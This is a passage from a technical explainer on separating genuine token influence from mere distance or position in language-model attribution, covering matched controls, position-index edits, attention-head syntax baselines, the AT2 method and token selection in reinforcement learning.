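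For a result based on many documents, the researcher also needs to know how much it would change with different documents. Sources in one document share a topic and a style, and often a target, so they aren't independent observations. Researchers therefore usually bootstrap by document. Thousands of times, they draw the same number of whole documents at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average excess. The middle 95 percent of the results form a confidence interval. Li and colleagues resampled whole sequences 10,000 times in this way for their position checks, and XU-RS keeps all the results for a question together when it resamples.

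Suppose a study has 50 documents with 200 picked sources each. The average excess varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.10, and individual values vary within documents with a standard deviation of 0.30. Treating the 10,000 values as independent gives a standard error of 0.003, while accounting for their grouping by document gives 0.014. An average excess of 0.02 would be more than six standard errors from zero by the first calculation and 1.4 by the second.

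### The same correction in genetics

Biologists use the same arithmetic on Hi-C maps, which record how often places on a chromosome touch. Places close together along the chromosome touch much more often, whatever their function. *Capture Hi-C identifies the chromatin interactome of colorectal cancer risk loci* found that contact fell with distance to the power −0.97 over long distances, which is close to 1/d, but to the power −0.52 over shorter ones. One straight line on a log scale therefore wouldn't fit the whole range. The observed-over-expected correction, which *Removing unwanted variation between samples in Hi-C experiments* credits to Lieberman-Aiden and colleagues, divides each count by the average count at the same distance. If two places touch 30 times and the average at that distance is 10, the corrected value is a lift of 3. Where few pairs share a distance, *Hi-C Chromatin Interaction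 Networks Predict Co-expression in the Mouse Cortex* adds pairs from neighbouring distances, much like using bins that widen further out. *Integration of chromosome conformation and gene expression networks reveals regulatory mechanisms* instead fits a smooth decreasing curve, a more flexible version of the regression on log distance. The correction is easier in genetics because one chromosome has many pairs of places at most distances, while a language model's target has only one token at each.

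## What can be done when no comparable text lies at the same distance?

A target has exactly one token at each distance. Far from the target this hardly matters, because the tokens at distances 299 and 301 are good substitutes for the one at 300. But next to the target, influence changes so sharply with distance that the adjacent token, which often has the highest score, has no substitute in the same text.

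The control then has to come from another text or from an altered version of the same text. Each of the four designs below keeps some properties fixed and changes others.

| Design | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Take controls from other targets | Distance, position in the text | The target and all the other text |
| Replace the text in the same slot | The target, and the place of every other token | How well the slot fits the text around it |
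| Move the source | The source's words, the target's words | The order or distance of other text |
| Change the position index | Every word and its place in the text | The distances that the attention heads respond to |

### Controls from other targets

In the locksmith sentence, "a" has an influence of 1.39 at distance 1. To see whether that is unusual, a researcher can compare it with the tokens adjacent to other targets at similar positions in their own texts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adjacent tokens have an average influence of 0.80 across all targets, but 1.30 when an article comes before a singular noun. The excess influence of "a" is then 0.59 by the first comparison and 0.09 by the second, so it is more influential than the average adjacent token but about average for an article before a singular noun.

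This design makes the text unnatural only through the removal itself. Its weakness is that targets differ in both type and predictability. If the rest of the context makes a target almost certain, every source will have little influence on it. Averaging over many targets helps only if the method doesn't pick more sources for some kinds of target than for others.

The average also has to come from the model component being measured. Oskin found a lift of 3.80 for tokens that follow a two-token match, pooled over all heads. Among 13 heads that specialise in copying from distant text, each compared with its own average at that distance, the lift ranged from about 4 to 176. An average pooled over all heads would be a poor baseline for any one of these heads.

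### Replacing the text in the same slot

A second design leaves the target alone and puts other text of equal length, r, where the source s was. If we measure the influence of both against an empty slot, the excess influence is

Subtracting log p(t | empty) from both log p(t | s) and log p(t | r) leaves the difference between them unchanged: [log p(t | s) − log p(t | empty)] − [log p(t | r) − log p(t | empty)] = log p(t | s) − log p(t | r).

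The empty slot cancels out, so the choice of placeholder no longer matters. Suppose a model gives "locksmith" a probability of 0.40 when Maria has lost her keys, 0.01 when she has lost her phone, 0.04 for her wallet and 0.005 for her dog. The excess influence of "keys", averaged over the three replacements, is then 3.46 nats of log probability.

The choice of replacement matters much more when the replaced word is next to the target. If "the" replaces "a" and gives "locksmith" a probability of 0.30, the excess is 0.29. If "river" replaces "a" and gives "locksmith" a probability of 0.0001, the excess is 8.29, mostly because "river" breaks the grammar.

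Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, corrected attention for position by replacing a document with a dummy document in the same slot. They gave Vicuna-7B a question and 10 or 20 retrieved documents, one of which contained the answer. The model attended most to the documents at the beginning and end, even after the documents had been shuffled. Hsieh and colleagues assumed that the attention a document receives is the sum of its relevance and a bias that depends only on its slot. They used the dummy's attention as an estimate of that bias and subtracted it from the real document's attention.

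A test of the assumption that relevance and slot bias add together used 100 questions with 20 documents each. When one document got more attention in one slot than in another, a second document did too in 83 percent of comparisons. When one document got more attention than another in the same slot, it also got more in a different slot in 72 percent of comparisons. The difference in attention between two documents in one slot had a rank correlation of 0.76 with their difference in another. A model that multiplied relevance and bias did about as well, at 0.75, so these data don't settle whether to subtract the slot's effect or divide by it.

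The correction still helped a lot. When the right document was in the middle of 20, raw attention ranked it in the top three 21 percent of the time, slightly above the 15 percent expected by chance. The subtraction raised this to 68 percent.

Hsieh and colleagues then changed the model's attention to match the corrected scores. Accuracy rose in 22 of 24 combinations of model, task and document position. Both exceptions were for Vicuna when the right document came first. With 20 documents, its accuracy fell from 72 to 66 percent. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) warns of the same problem in search, where strong correction makes text late in a document easier to find but early text harder to find.

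*How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues, 2026) tested a related correction, which leaves the documents in place, replaces the question with "N/A", and subtracts the resulting scores from the original ones. The study scored documents in their original order and in four shuffled orders. For Gemma-3-4B on a set of scientific claims, the correction raised the rank correlation between the original and shuffled orders from 0.29 to 0.49. The correlation would be 1 if order had no effect, so much of the positional effect remained. The other two models and a second dataset gave similar results.

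Karypis and colleagues also found that subtraction can remove real information. In one task, each question came with a long description of the user and their needs. Replacing only the question left this description in the baseline, where it still directed attention to the relevant documents. Subtracting that baseline cut Gemma's ranking score from 0.58 to 0.28 (1 is perfect). Removing the description from the baseline as well raised the score to 0.83. A dummy document that happened to be relevant to the question would cause the same error.

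Replacement text can also make the model's predictions worse by introducing misleading content. In an 8,000-token document, Oskin left the keys of distant tokens unchanged and altered their value vectors, which carry the content. Setting the values to zero raised the average loss (the negative log probability per token) by 0.82, while giving tokens the values of other words raised it by about 3. Replacing actual text changes keys and values together, so the harm may be smaller, but misleading new content could still cause part of a measured drop.

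### Moving the same text

Reordering documents or adding filler can place the same source at several distances, producing a proximity profile for that source alone. Oskin did this with a hidden seven-digit code. The question asking for the code described the item but shared none of its content words. Llama-3.1-8B gave the right code 89 percent of the time from 1,000 tokens away, 61 percent from 3,000, 44 percent from 5,000, 28 percent from 10,000 and 17 percent from 20,000.

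As with Mistral-7B, distance mattered far less when the question repeated the item's own word. Llama-3.1-8B still succeeded in 15 of 16 such cases from 128,000 tokens away. The decline therefore depends on how the source is connected to the question, so a correction estimated from one kind of connection could be badly wrong for another.

Reordering the context suits text that makes sense in any order, such as retrieved documents or items in a list. But moving "keys" next to "locksmith" would break the sentence, and a step in a calculation has to come after the steps it uses. Inserting filler changes the distance while preserving the order, but it also moves everything before the filler further from the target.

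Moving a passage also changes the text before it, and therefore the passage's own vectors. *LLM Biases* (2026) avoids this problem in its mathematical analysis by assuming that two tokens at different distances have identical keys, so any difference in attention comes from position. To approximate this condition in a real model, a researcher has to change the distance without moving the text.

### Changing the position index

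With rotary positional encoding, a token's apparent position can be changed, because position enters the token's key only as a rotation. Rotating the stored key further makes attention heads score the token as if it were at a different position, without changing its text or value vector.

Oskin tried 25 such edits on 300 documents, each with a hidden code far from the question. Mistral-7B found the code in all 7,500 trials, even when every distant key had the same position. Within the 32,000-token range the model was trained on, only placement at distance zero, the position of the current token, failed. Accuracy was 96 percent with the code's keys placed 60,000 tokens back, but fell to 21 percent at 100,000.

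This is probably because a distant match relies on the pairs of numbers that rotate slowly. Of the 64 pairs in each head, 39 turn by less than about a radian over 200 tokens, but only 15 do over the full 32,000. By then the fast pairs have turned many times and no longer give a consistent signal of distance.

Oskin concludes that distant matches don't depend on position. The evidence is good for copying a code, but copying either succeeds or fails, so the test could miss small changes in log probability. Average loss is a finer measure, and it hardly changed when the whole distant history shared one position just beyond the nearest 8,000 tokens (2.1863, against 2.1857 normally). But average loss can't show much about distant text either, because most predictions depend mainly on nearby text. In the same comparison, the model found 14 of 16 codes with the shared position but only 7 when the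 same stored keys had their true distances, so position can matter for distant text too.

The evidence about nearby text is indirect, because Oskin kept the nearest tokens at their true positions. Removing all but the 15 slowest pairs from older keys raised the loss by 0.032 when applied to keys more than 1,024 tokens back, but by only 0.007 when it started at 4,096. The fast pairs therefore matter more for nearer text, which supports Oskin's view that recent tokens need their true positions.

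Changing a position index doesn't work at all for the adjacent token, because it can't weaken the direct path from that token's vector to the prediction.

Changing the index also doesn't remove all information about the original position. With all distant keys assigned the same position, Mistral-7B still correctly identified which of two distant mentions came first in 75 percent of 40 cases, where guessing would give 50 percent. Earlier layers had already written information about order into the keys and values.

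Other studies show that index changes can have large effects. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) compresses the positions of text that seems irrelevant to the question, but only for the fast pairs. This brings relevant sentences closer. On questions that share few words with the evidence, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 28.5 to 46.1 percent. An older method, Ms-PoE, which applies the same change whatever the question is, lowered average accuracy in all four models tested.

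The gain for Qwen seems to conflict with Oskin's finding that moving a described item closer didn't help Mistral-7B, which found it in 1 of 25 cases either way. But the two studies used different models and edits, and compression also blurs the order of the irrelevant text, so the gain may not come from the shorter distance.

### When the later text should win

These designs treat the effect of position as something to remove. Sometimes it is part of the correct rule. Consider a program with the lines

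x = 3 … x = 5 … print x

The correct output is 5, because the later assignment replaces the earlier one. Suppose a model gives "5" a probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.04 when "x = 5" is removed and rises to 0.96 when "x = 3" is removed. The later assignment then has an influence of 3.17, and the earlier one has an influence of −0.01.

Matching on distance in tokens works here, because an unrelated line at the same distance, such as "y = 7", has an influence near zero, and the excess influence of "x = 5" is still about 3.17. Moving the source is a problem, because swapping the two assignments changes the correct answer to 3. Matching too closely is also a problem, because if every control is the latest assignment to the printed variable in some other program, the controls will have an influence of about 3.17 too, and the excess will disappear. The researcher should therefore match the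 number of tokens but not the order of assignments to the same variable.

In a more extreme case, distance alone determines which token matters. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) studies a task in which the tokens are random and the target is always a copy of the token a fixed number of places back (its source). Suppose there are 100 possible tokens and the model has learned the task perfectly. Masking the source lowers the target's probability from 1 to 0.01, an influence of 4.61, and no other token has any influence. But every other target's source is at the same distance and also has an influence of 4.61, so controls from other targets give an excess of zero. Same-slot replacement gives a large excess because, unlike those controls, it tests whether the content of the slot matters, and a different token there would change the answer.

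A model also needs more than a preference for recent text to follow the latest assignment. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models long lists in which 46 categories repeatedly received new values, then asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates, and the errors were mostly old values. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value in the same lists. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94 percent for both. With 300, it was 25 percent for the first value and 3 percent for the latest, although the first was thousands of entries further back. The gap varied widely across models and was small for Claude Opus 4.5.

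Recency can also lead a model to the wrong variable. In an example from *When Context Changes* (2026), a user changes their favourite music from folk to classical and much later sets their meal style to pescatarian. Asked for the current music genre, the model answers "pescatarian". The correct rule is to use the latest value of the right variable, not just the latest value in the context. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, found that a small transformer first learned a shortcut that favoured early assignments, and only later learned to follow the assignments. A high score for the correct assignment therefore doesn't show which rule a model is using. Varying the distance while keeping the order of assignments fixed would help to distinguish between the rules.

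### Total influence and influence beyond distance

Total influence is the measured effect of removing a source, with no correction. Influence beyond distance is how much that effect exceeds the effect of removing matched controls. The table shows two sources with invented numbers.

| Source | Total influence | Average at that distance | Excess influence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An article at distance 1 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 0.09 | 1.07 |
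| A name at distance 300 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 10 |

Someone who wants to shorten a context without changing the output needs to know each part's total influence. Removing the article cuts the target's probability by three quarters, while removing the name cuts it by only about a tenth. Someone checking whether a planted instruction changed an answer also needs total influence, because an instruction right before the answer is just as harmful even if other text there would also have had an effect.

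Testing whether a method finds anything besides nearness requires measuring how much influence a source has beyond what its distance predicts. By that measure, the article is ordinary and the name stands out, at least in relative terms. A source with a low excess is typical for its position, but the model may still depend on it.

A simpler approach is to discard all sources within some distance of the target. This stops the nearest text from dominating the results but also removes real effects. If average influence is exactly 1/d, the nearest 10 of 1,000 tokens account for 39 percent of the summed influence. They may include a "not" that reverses the meaning of the next word. In the copying task, if the source is three tokens back, discarding the nearest 10 tokens removes the only cause.

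Distant text can also affect the output through nearby text. Oskin hid a code and three similar ones in a long document, and controlled when Mistral-7B could attend to the passage containing the right code. The model gave the right code in 8 of 8 cases when it could attend to the passage from the question's key word onwards, but in only 2 of 8 when it could do so only while predicting the first digit. The key word comes shortly before the answer, so an analysis that discards nearby sources would leave out the word that connects the question to the distant passage. Reporting nearby sources separately, with controls from other targets, shows their effects without inflating the results for distant text.

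## Does an importance score know more than distance?

A matched control tests only the few sources that a method picked, but most methods score every source. Three tests can show whether the full set of scores carries more information than distance does.

- **Baseline test:** compare the scores with a position-only baseline, a rule that uses a source's distance or position and never its content.
- **Within-bin test:** check whether influential sources score higher than other sources at about the same distance.
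- **Prediction test:** fit a curve that predicts influence from distance, add the scores, and check whether the predictions improve on texts that played no part in the fit.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a context has 20 tokens near the target and 80 far from it. Removing each token in turn shows that 10 of the near tokens and 4 of the far ones are influential, meaning their influence is above some threshold.

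A common measure of a ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen influential token scores higher than a randomly chosen non-influential one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores have an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

The rule "near" gives every near token a score of 1 and every far token a score of 0. With 14 influential tokens and 86 others, there are 1,204 pairs to compare. In 760 pairs the influential token is near and the other is far, so the rule ranks them correctly. In 40 pairs it is the other way round. The remaining 404 pairs are ties, because both tokens are in the same band. The AUC is therefore

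(760 + 404 / 2) / 1,204 = 0.80.

This is the pooled AUC, which compares tokens regardless of distance. The within-bin AUC uses only the 404 pairs in which both tokens are in the same band. The rule gives both tokens in each of these pairs the same score, so its within-bin AUC is 0.50. It scores well in the pooled comparison even though it doesn't distinguish between near tokens.

Suppose a second method uses the text to flag important tokens. Among the near tokens, it flags 7 of the 10 influential ones and 3 of the 10 others. Among the far tokens, it flags 3 of the 4 influential ones and 19 of the 76 others. The last row of the table combines the two methods by ranking near tokens above far ones and, within each band, flagged tokens above unflagged ones.

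| Score | Pooled AUC | Within-bin AUC | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.80 | 0.50 | 27% |
| Flag | 0.73 | 0.74 | 12% |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.74 | 35% |

The flag fails the baseline test, because its pooled AUC is below that of "near", but it easily passes the within-bin test. A score can therefore contain information about content even if it loses to a position-only baseline. Losing means that distance alone is better than the score alone for finding influential tokens.

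The last column is for the prediction test, which treats influence as 1 for an influential token and 0 for any other. Predicting the overall average of 0.14 for every token gives a mean squared error of 0.120. Predicting each band's own average, 0.50 for near tokens and 0.05 for far ones, lowers the error by 27 percent, to 0.088. Using separate averages for flagged and unflagged tokens in each band lowers it to 0.078, 35 percent below the original error. The flag alone reduces the error by 12 percent, and it adds about 8 percentage points to the reduction from distance.

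In a real study, the researcher would calculate the averages from one set of documents and measure the error on another. If the researcher used the same documents for both, even a meaningless score would appear to help a little, because adding a score can never make the best fit worse.

### Ways the tests can mislead

The within-bin AUC of "near" is 0.50 by construction, because the rule gives every token in a band the same score. Ranking tokens by exact distance can do much better. Suppose the near band covers distances 1 to 20 and the influential tokens are at distances 1 to 7, 9, 12 and 15. Ranking by distance then has an AUC of 0.91 within the band, because wide bins leave residual confounding. A within-bin AUC above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a method captures more than distance, and the method should also have a higher within-bin AUC than exact distance does.

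Bins can also contribute unequally to the overall AUC. In the example, the far band has 304 of the 404 pairs and the near band has 100. If a method had an AUC of 0.9 in the near band and 0.5 in the far band, weighting by pairs would give 0.60, while a simple average of the two bands would give 0.70. Reporting each bin separately avoids choosing between these weightings and shows where the method works.

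A single target gives little evidence about the quality of a ranking. With the counts in this example, the within-bin AUC of random scores without ties would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.12. With 50 independent targets like this one, it would be 0.017.

The prediction test needs a flexible curve for distance. A straight line predicts values that are too low for the tokens closest to the target, so any score that favours those tokens will improve the predictions, even if it depends only on distance. Separate averages for narrow distance bins avoid this, as does a smooth curve that can bend sharply near the target. The test should also account for position from the start of the text. Otherwise, a score that favours opening tokens may improve the predictions only because it reflects a peak that depends on position.

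The prediction test has the advantage of needing no threshold for "influential". It also measures how much the score adds, whereas a within-bin AUC measures only how well the score ranks.

### Attention heads and fixed offsets

By 2019, researchers were using position-only baselines to test whether some attention heads follow grammar, for example by attending from a verb to its object. Related words are often a fixed number of words apart, so a head that always attends to the next word can seem to follow a grammatical relation.

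In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined BERT's 144 attention heads. For each word, they treated the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction. They compared these predictions with the grammatical links that linguists had marked in Wall Street Journal articles. For each relation, they also found the fixed offset that most often picked the correct word. For example, in "called a locksmith", an offset of −2 from "locksmith" correctly picks the verb "called".

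| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| Verb and direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Noun and determiner, such as "the" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Verb and subject | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Verb and particle, as in "give up" | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Noun and adjective | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Two nouns in a compound | 70.4% | 70.2% |

The highest accuracy in the table, 99.1 percent for particles, is only 8 points above the offset baseline. The head for objects of prepositions is much less accurate but is 42 points above its baseline, so it provides better evidence that attention depends on more than position. The head for compound nouns is no better than its baseline.

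In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) called a head in a translation model syntactic only if its accuracy was at least 10 percent higher than the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent relative position. For English to Russian, they report four comparisons per relation, one for each direction of the link in each of two collections of training text. The best heads beat this baseline by 10 to 32 percentage points for subjects and by 15 to 38 for direct objects.

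Adjectives and adverbs were harder. For adjectives the margins were 1, 1, 2 and 10 points, so only one reached ten. For adverbs they were 2, 5, 6 and 9. None of the adverb comparisons passes if the 10 percent threshold means percentage points, but three pass if it means 10 percent of the baseline's accuracy. For instance, 42 percent accuracy against a baseline of 33 percent is a difference of 9 points but an improvement of 27 percent.

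An attention head that depends on position alone can fail a comparison with a fixed offset and still be essential to the output. Voita and colleagues called a head positional if its strongest attention went to the same relative position at least 90 percent of the time, which in practice was always the previous or next word. They used a method that traces a prediction back through the network and found that many of these heads were among the largest contributors to the translation. When they trained the model to work with fewer heads, the positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed.

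In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019), Htut, Phang and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger models and added a control with random weights. The table shows three of their results for BERT, which ignore the direction of each link.

| Relation | Trained BERT, best head | Fixed offset | Random BERT, best head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and object | 86.4% | 40.5% | 12.9% |
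| Verb and subject | 60.7% | 40.4% | 16.8% |
| Noun and adjective | 84.0% | 78.7% | 11.1% |

The random model shows how much a researcher can gain by choosing the best of many heads, which is little here. It is a far weaker control than the offset. For adjectives, the trained head beats the random model by 73 points but beats the offset by only 5. A study with only the random control would have reported a large success that was mostly due to word order.

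Htut and colleagues also tested whether the attention weights of a single head could give the structure of a whole sentence. They built the tree of links with the highest total weight and compared it with a trivial tree that always branches to the right. Most of the trained models did better than the trivial tree, but only slightly, even though the comparison favoured them. Their trees were built from the correct root of the sentence, and the trivial tree was not.

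Heads can do better in combination. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier that used all of BERT's heads together with word vectors, and it found the correct link for 77 percent of words. It did substantially better than one of their baselines, a network that received the same kind of word vectors and the distance between the two words, but no attention weights. This comparison is close to the prediction test because the baseline already has distance and word identity, although the two networks also differ in form.

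A fixed offset controls only for a relation's most common distance, not for simple rules such as "choose the nearest noun", which depend on both distance and word type. Clark and colleagues used rules like these as stronger baselines when they tested whether heads link expressions for the same person or thing, such as "Maria" and "she".

| Rule for choosing the earlier expression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
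| Nearest expression | 27% |
| Nearest expression with the same main word | 52% |
| Best attention head | 65% |
| Nearest expression that passes a series of simple matching rules | 69% |

The head is more than twice as accurate as choosing by distance alone, but less accurate than a few rules for matching words, number and gender. It clearly uses more than distance, but the comparison doesn't show that it uses anything more sophisticated than those rules.

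All three of these studies measure whether attention agrees with grammar or reference, not whether it predicts influence.

### Attention compared with the average at the same distance

A fixed offset suits relations between neighbouring words but not copying, because the token being copied can be anywhere in the text. Oskin's lift handles this by comparing a head's attention to a token with that head's average attention at the same distance. When the most recent text also occurs earlier, the token that follows the earlier occurrence has a pooled lift of 1.71 if one token matches, 3.80 if two match and 4.6 if three or more match.

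The increase in lift from two matching tokens to three or more isn't consistent across heads. All 13 heads that most reliably copy from distant text had a higher lift for two matching tokens than for one. Only seven had a higher lift for three or more than for two, and five had a lower one. This is strong evidence that these heads respond to more than a single repeated word, but weaker evidence that each extra word increases attention further.

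The lift controls for distance and head but not for token type. Single-token matches probably involve common words more often than three-token matches do, because common words recur by chance. If a head attends more to names than to articles, that could explain part of the difference in lift. Comparing each token with others of the same type at the same distance would separate the effect of token type from that of match length.

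Oskin also compared the copying rule built from 16 far-reading heads, called reader heads, with a recency rule. The rules differ only in which earlier occurrence of the current word they copy from. The gain is again how much each rule improves the word-based forecaster's agreement with Mistral-7B's first choice. The two columns are for the two halves of the novels, since Oskin chose the heads on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves.

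| How the method chooses the earlier occurrence | Gain, first half held out | Gain, second half held out |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.30 | +0.49 |
| The latest one | +0.59 | +0.74 |
| Attention of all heads, added together | +0.77 | +0.38 |
| Attention of the 16 reader heads | +1.56 | +1.60 |

Copying the latest occurrence gives 38 to 46 percent of the gain, measured in percentage points, that the reader heads give. The heads therefore beat this baseline, but a rule that doesn't use attention accounts for a good part of their apparent skill. Summing attention over all the heads does worse than copying the latest occurrence in one of the two comparisons.

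Recency isn't the strongest rule that works without attention. Oskin tried four others, including one that chooses the occurrence whose preceding words best match the current ones. These rules added 0.83 to 0.96 points, or 53 to 60 percent of the reader heads' gain. When the forecaster already used the best of these rules, the reader heads still added 0.90 and 0.94 points on the held-out text. This comparison follows the same logic as the prediction test, but its baseline includes matching words as well as recency.

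The result supports the claim that these heads select distant text partly by its content, although the evidence is agreement with the model's predictions rather than influence on them.

### Scores learned from ablations

AT2, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues that learns how much to count each head, is trained directly on the effects of removing text. Its score for a source s is

score(s) = θ₁A₁(s) + θ₂A₂(s) + … + θₙAₙ(s),

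where Aₕ(s) is the total attention that head h gives to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the target. The weight θₕ is the same for every text, so the method has to learn it only once per model.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the weights from 2,000 examples. They made 32 random ablations of each example, blocking attention to each token with a probability of one half, and recorded how probable the original output was each time. The method predicts the effect of an ablation by adding up the scores of the sources that remain, and training adjusts the weights until these predictions correlate with the measured results. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new text afterwards takes less time than a single run.

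Two metrics evaluate the scores. The top-k drop is the fall in the target's log probability when the k highest-scoring sources are removed together, with k = 5 in the experiments. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured probabilities across new random ablations. Each prediction is the sum of the scores of the sources that are kept. If three sources have scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, keeping the first and third gives 2.1, and keeping the second and third gives 0.6, so the target should be more probable in the first case.

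AT2 consistently did better than gradients and average attention on both metrics. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each text, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. These results cover summaries, answers to questions, and final responses that follow a model's written reasoning. Weights learned from a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as weights learned from the task being tested.

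The main comparison has only these three kinds of baseline, and none of them uses recency alone. This omission matters because neither metric corrects for distance. If removals have effects that add up, and each source is removed independently with probability one half, the ordinary correlation between predictions and results is

Σ sᵢIᵢ / √(Σ sᵢ² × Σ Iᵢ²),

where sᵢ is the score of source i and Iᵢ is its influence. (LDS uses ranks, but the two usually agree closely.) The correlation will be high whenever high scores go to influential sources, whatever the reason.

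The locksmith sentence shows what rules that ignore content can achieve. In the table, the influences of the sentence's eight words are assumed to add up, and two words are removed instead of five.

| Score for each word | Top-2 drop | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Its true influence | 4.39 | 1.00 |
| 1 / distance | 2.31 | 0.60 |
| The same for every word | 1.47 on average | 0.60 |

Ranking by nearness picks "called" and "a", and removing them produces more than half of the largest possible drop. The ranking's correlation is 0.60, but giving every word the same score does just as well. Equal scores predict that the target becomes less probable as more words are removed, which is generally true. They would have a much lower correlation in a long context where only a few sources matter. An LDS value is hard to interpret without both an equal-score baseline and a distance baseline on the same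 texts.

How much recency could explain depends on the task. In the paper's question-answering example, the question comes between the context and the response, so the steepest part of the proximity profile lies outside the sources being scored. In a news summary, a rule that favours the opening sentences might be a stronger baseline than recency, because articles usually put the main facts first. Recency is likely to be strongest when the sources are reasoning sentences and the target is the final response, since a model often states its conclusion just before responding.

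AT2 can also learn a preference for nearby text. Some heads attend to recent tokens whatever they contain, and training will give these heads positive weights if that helps predict the effects of ablations. Such weights would be correct for predicting total influence, but they would raise both metrics without helping AT2 choose between two sources at the same distance.

A fair baseline would use the same ablations to learn one weight per distance bin instead of one per head. The baseline test would compare it with AT2 on held-out texts, and the prediction test would fit both sets of weights together. For the top-5 drop, the control would remove five random sources together, drawn from the same bins as the top five.

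Some indirect evidence suggests that AT2 scores reflect more than distance. On HotpotQA, where two of several passages contain the answer and the rest are distractors, keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the answers, and it helped more than selecting passages by average attention. If the relevant passages can be anywhere in the context, keeping only the most recent passages would often discard relevant ones. A direct comparison between AT2 and keeping the most recent passages would settle the question for this task and would be easy to run.

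### Choosing tokens for training

Importance scores are also used in reinforcement learning, where a model answers problems, receives a reward for correct answers, and training adjusts its weights to make the rewarded text more likely. Researchers use the scores to find which tokens of an answer are worth learning from. These scores don't refer to one particular target, so the confound is a token's position in the response rather than its distance from a target. Early tokens may set up the problem and late ones may state the result, so position can affect how useful a token is for training.

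*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores tokens by attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention when it processes a token. The entropy is divided by its maximum possible value, so the score is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and 1 if it is spread evenly over the whole context. For example, attention split equally between two tokens out of 100 scores 0.15. Without this division, later tokens would get higher values because the maximum rises as the context gets longer.

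They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, using only 20 percent of the tokens in each response. Training on the lowest-entropy tokens was stable but made less progress on the hardest problems. Training on the highest-entropy tokens failed in 5 of 8 runs, often because the responses became very short. The other 3 runs averaged 12.3 percent accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 5.8 percent for training on all tokens.

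To check whether position could explain these results, Li and colleagues trained on only the first 20 percent of each response or only the last 20 percent. Training on the first part gave near-zero accuracy, and responses quickly became shorter. Training on the last part worked better, but still much worse than training on all the tokens, and performance often declined later on. They conclude that attention entropy isn't simply a proxy for position.

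The controls use the same responses and match the number of selected tokens, but not their positions. High-entropy tokens can come from any part of a response, while each control takes a continuous block from one end. The experiment therefore rules out the explanation that low- or high-entropy tokens behave like the first or last fifth of a response, but their mix of positions could still affect the result.

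In the same study, training on a random 20 percent of tokens from the whole response gave an accuracy of 42.6 percent, compared with 43.6 percent for all tokens in the same setup. Training on the first 20 percent used just as many tokens but almost completely failed. Where the tokens lie, or whether they form a continuous block, can therefore greatly affect accuracy.

The paper's example response also has relatively high attention entropy at the beginning. If that is typical, the high-entropy group contains many early tokens, which could explain why a model trained on it tends to collapse into short responses, as it did when trained on only the first part. One example isn't enough to show that position is the cause. A better control would draw individual tokens at random with the same mix of positions as the high-entropy ones.

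Li and colleagues include position-matched random tokens in their list of controls, but the appendix on alternative explanations reports results only for the two ends of the response, prediction uncertainty, and the size of the training signal. In another experiment, they kept all the tokens and varied their weights by entropy, which raised average accuracy from 34.4 to as much as 37.4 percent. This is good evidence that the weighting helps, but the main results don't compare it with weights that depend only on position.

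Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, score each token by how predictable it was to the model. They take its log probability, subtract the average for the response and divide by the standard deviation:

score = (log p − average log p) / standard deviation.

A token with a log probability of −0.2 in a response with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6 has a score of +0.5. To find stretches of useful reasoning, the method adds up the scores in a sliding window of, for example, 10 tokens. It keeps the highest-scoring windows that don't overlap and treats the tokens outside them as redundant.

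One of their examples follows the word "Wait" through a single reasoning trace.

| Position of "Wait" | Score | The paper's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | +0.47 | Productive |
| 103 | +0.22 | Productive |
| 575 | −3.87 | Wasteful |
| 1,273 | −4.13 | Wasteful |

Using the same word each time controls for token type, but the cases aren't matched on position. The rule "early is productive and late is wasteful" sorts these four cases as well as the score does. A useful comparison would need productive and wasteful uses of "Wait" from the same part of the trace, across many traces.

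The score also varies with position more generally, because an answer that restates a result is easy to predict. Across the models studied, the share of tokens with positive scores was 3 to 20 percent higher in the final answer than in the reasoning before it. High scores can therefore reflect both location and repetition. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a model's repeated errors can be predictable too.

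Training with these scores made responses much shorter. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, one version of the method reached 42.3 percent accuracy with 2,023 tokens per response, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy with 4,461. But the method both selects tokens and penalises length, so this comparison can't show how much the choice of tokens contributed. Using the same penalty with randomly placed windows would separate the two effects.

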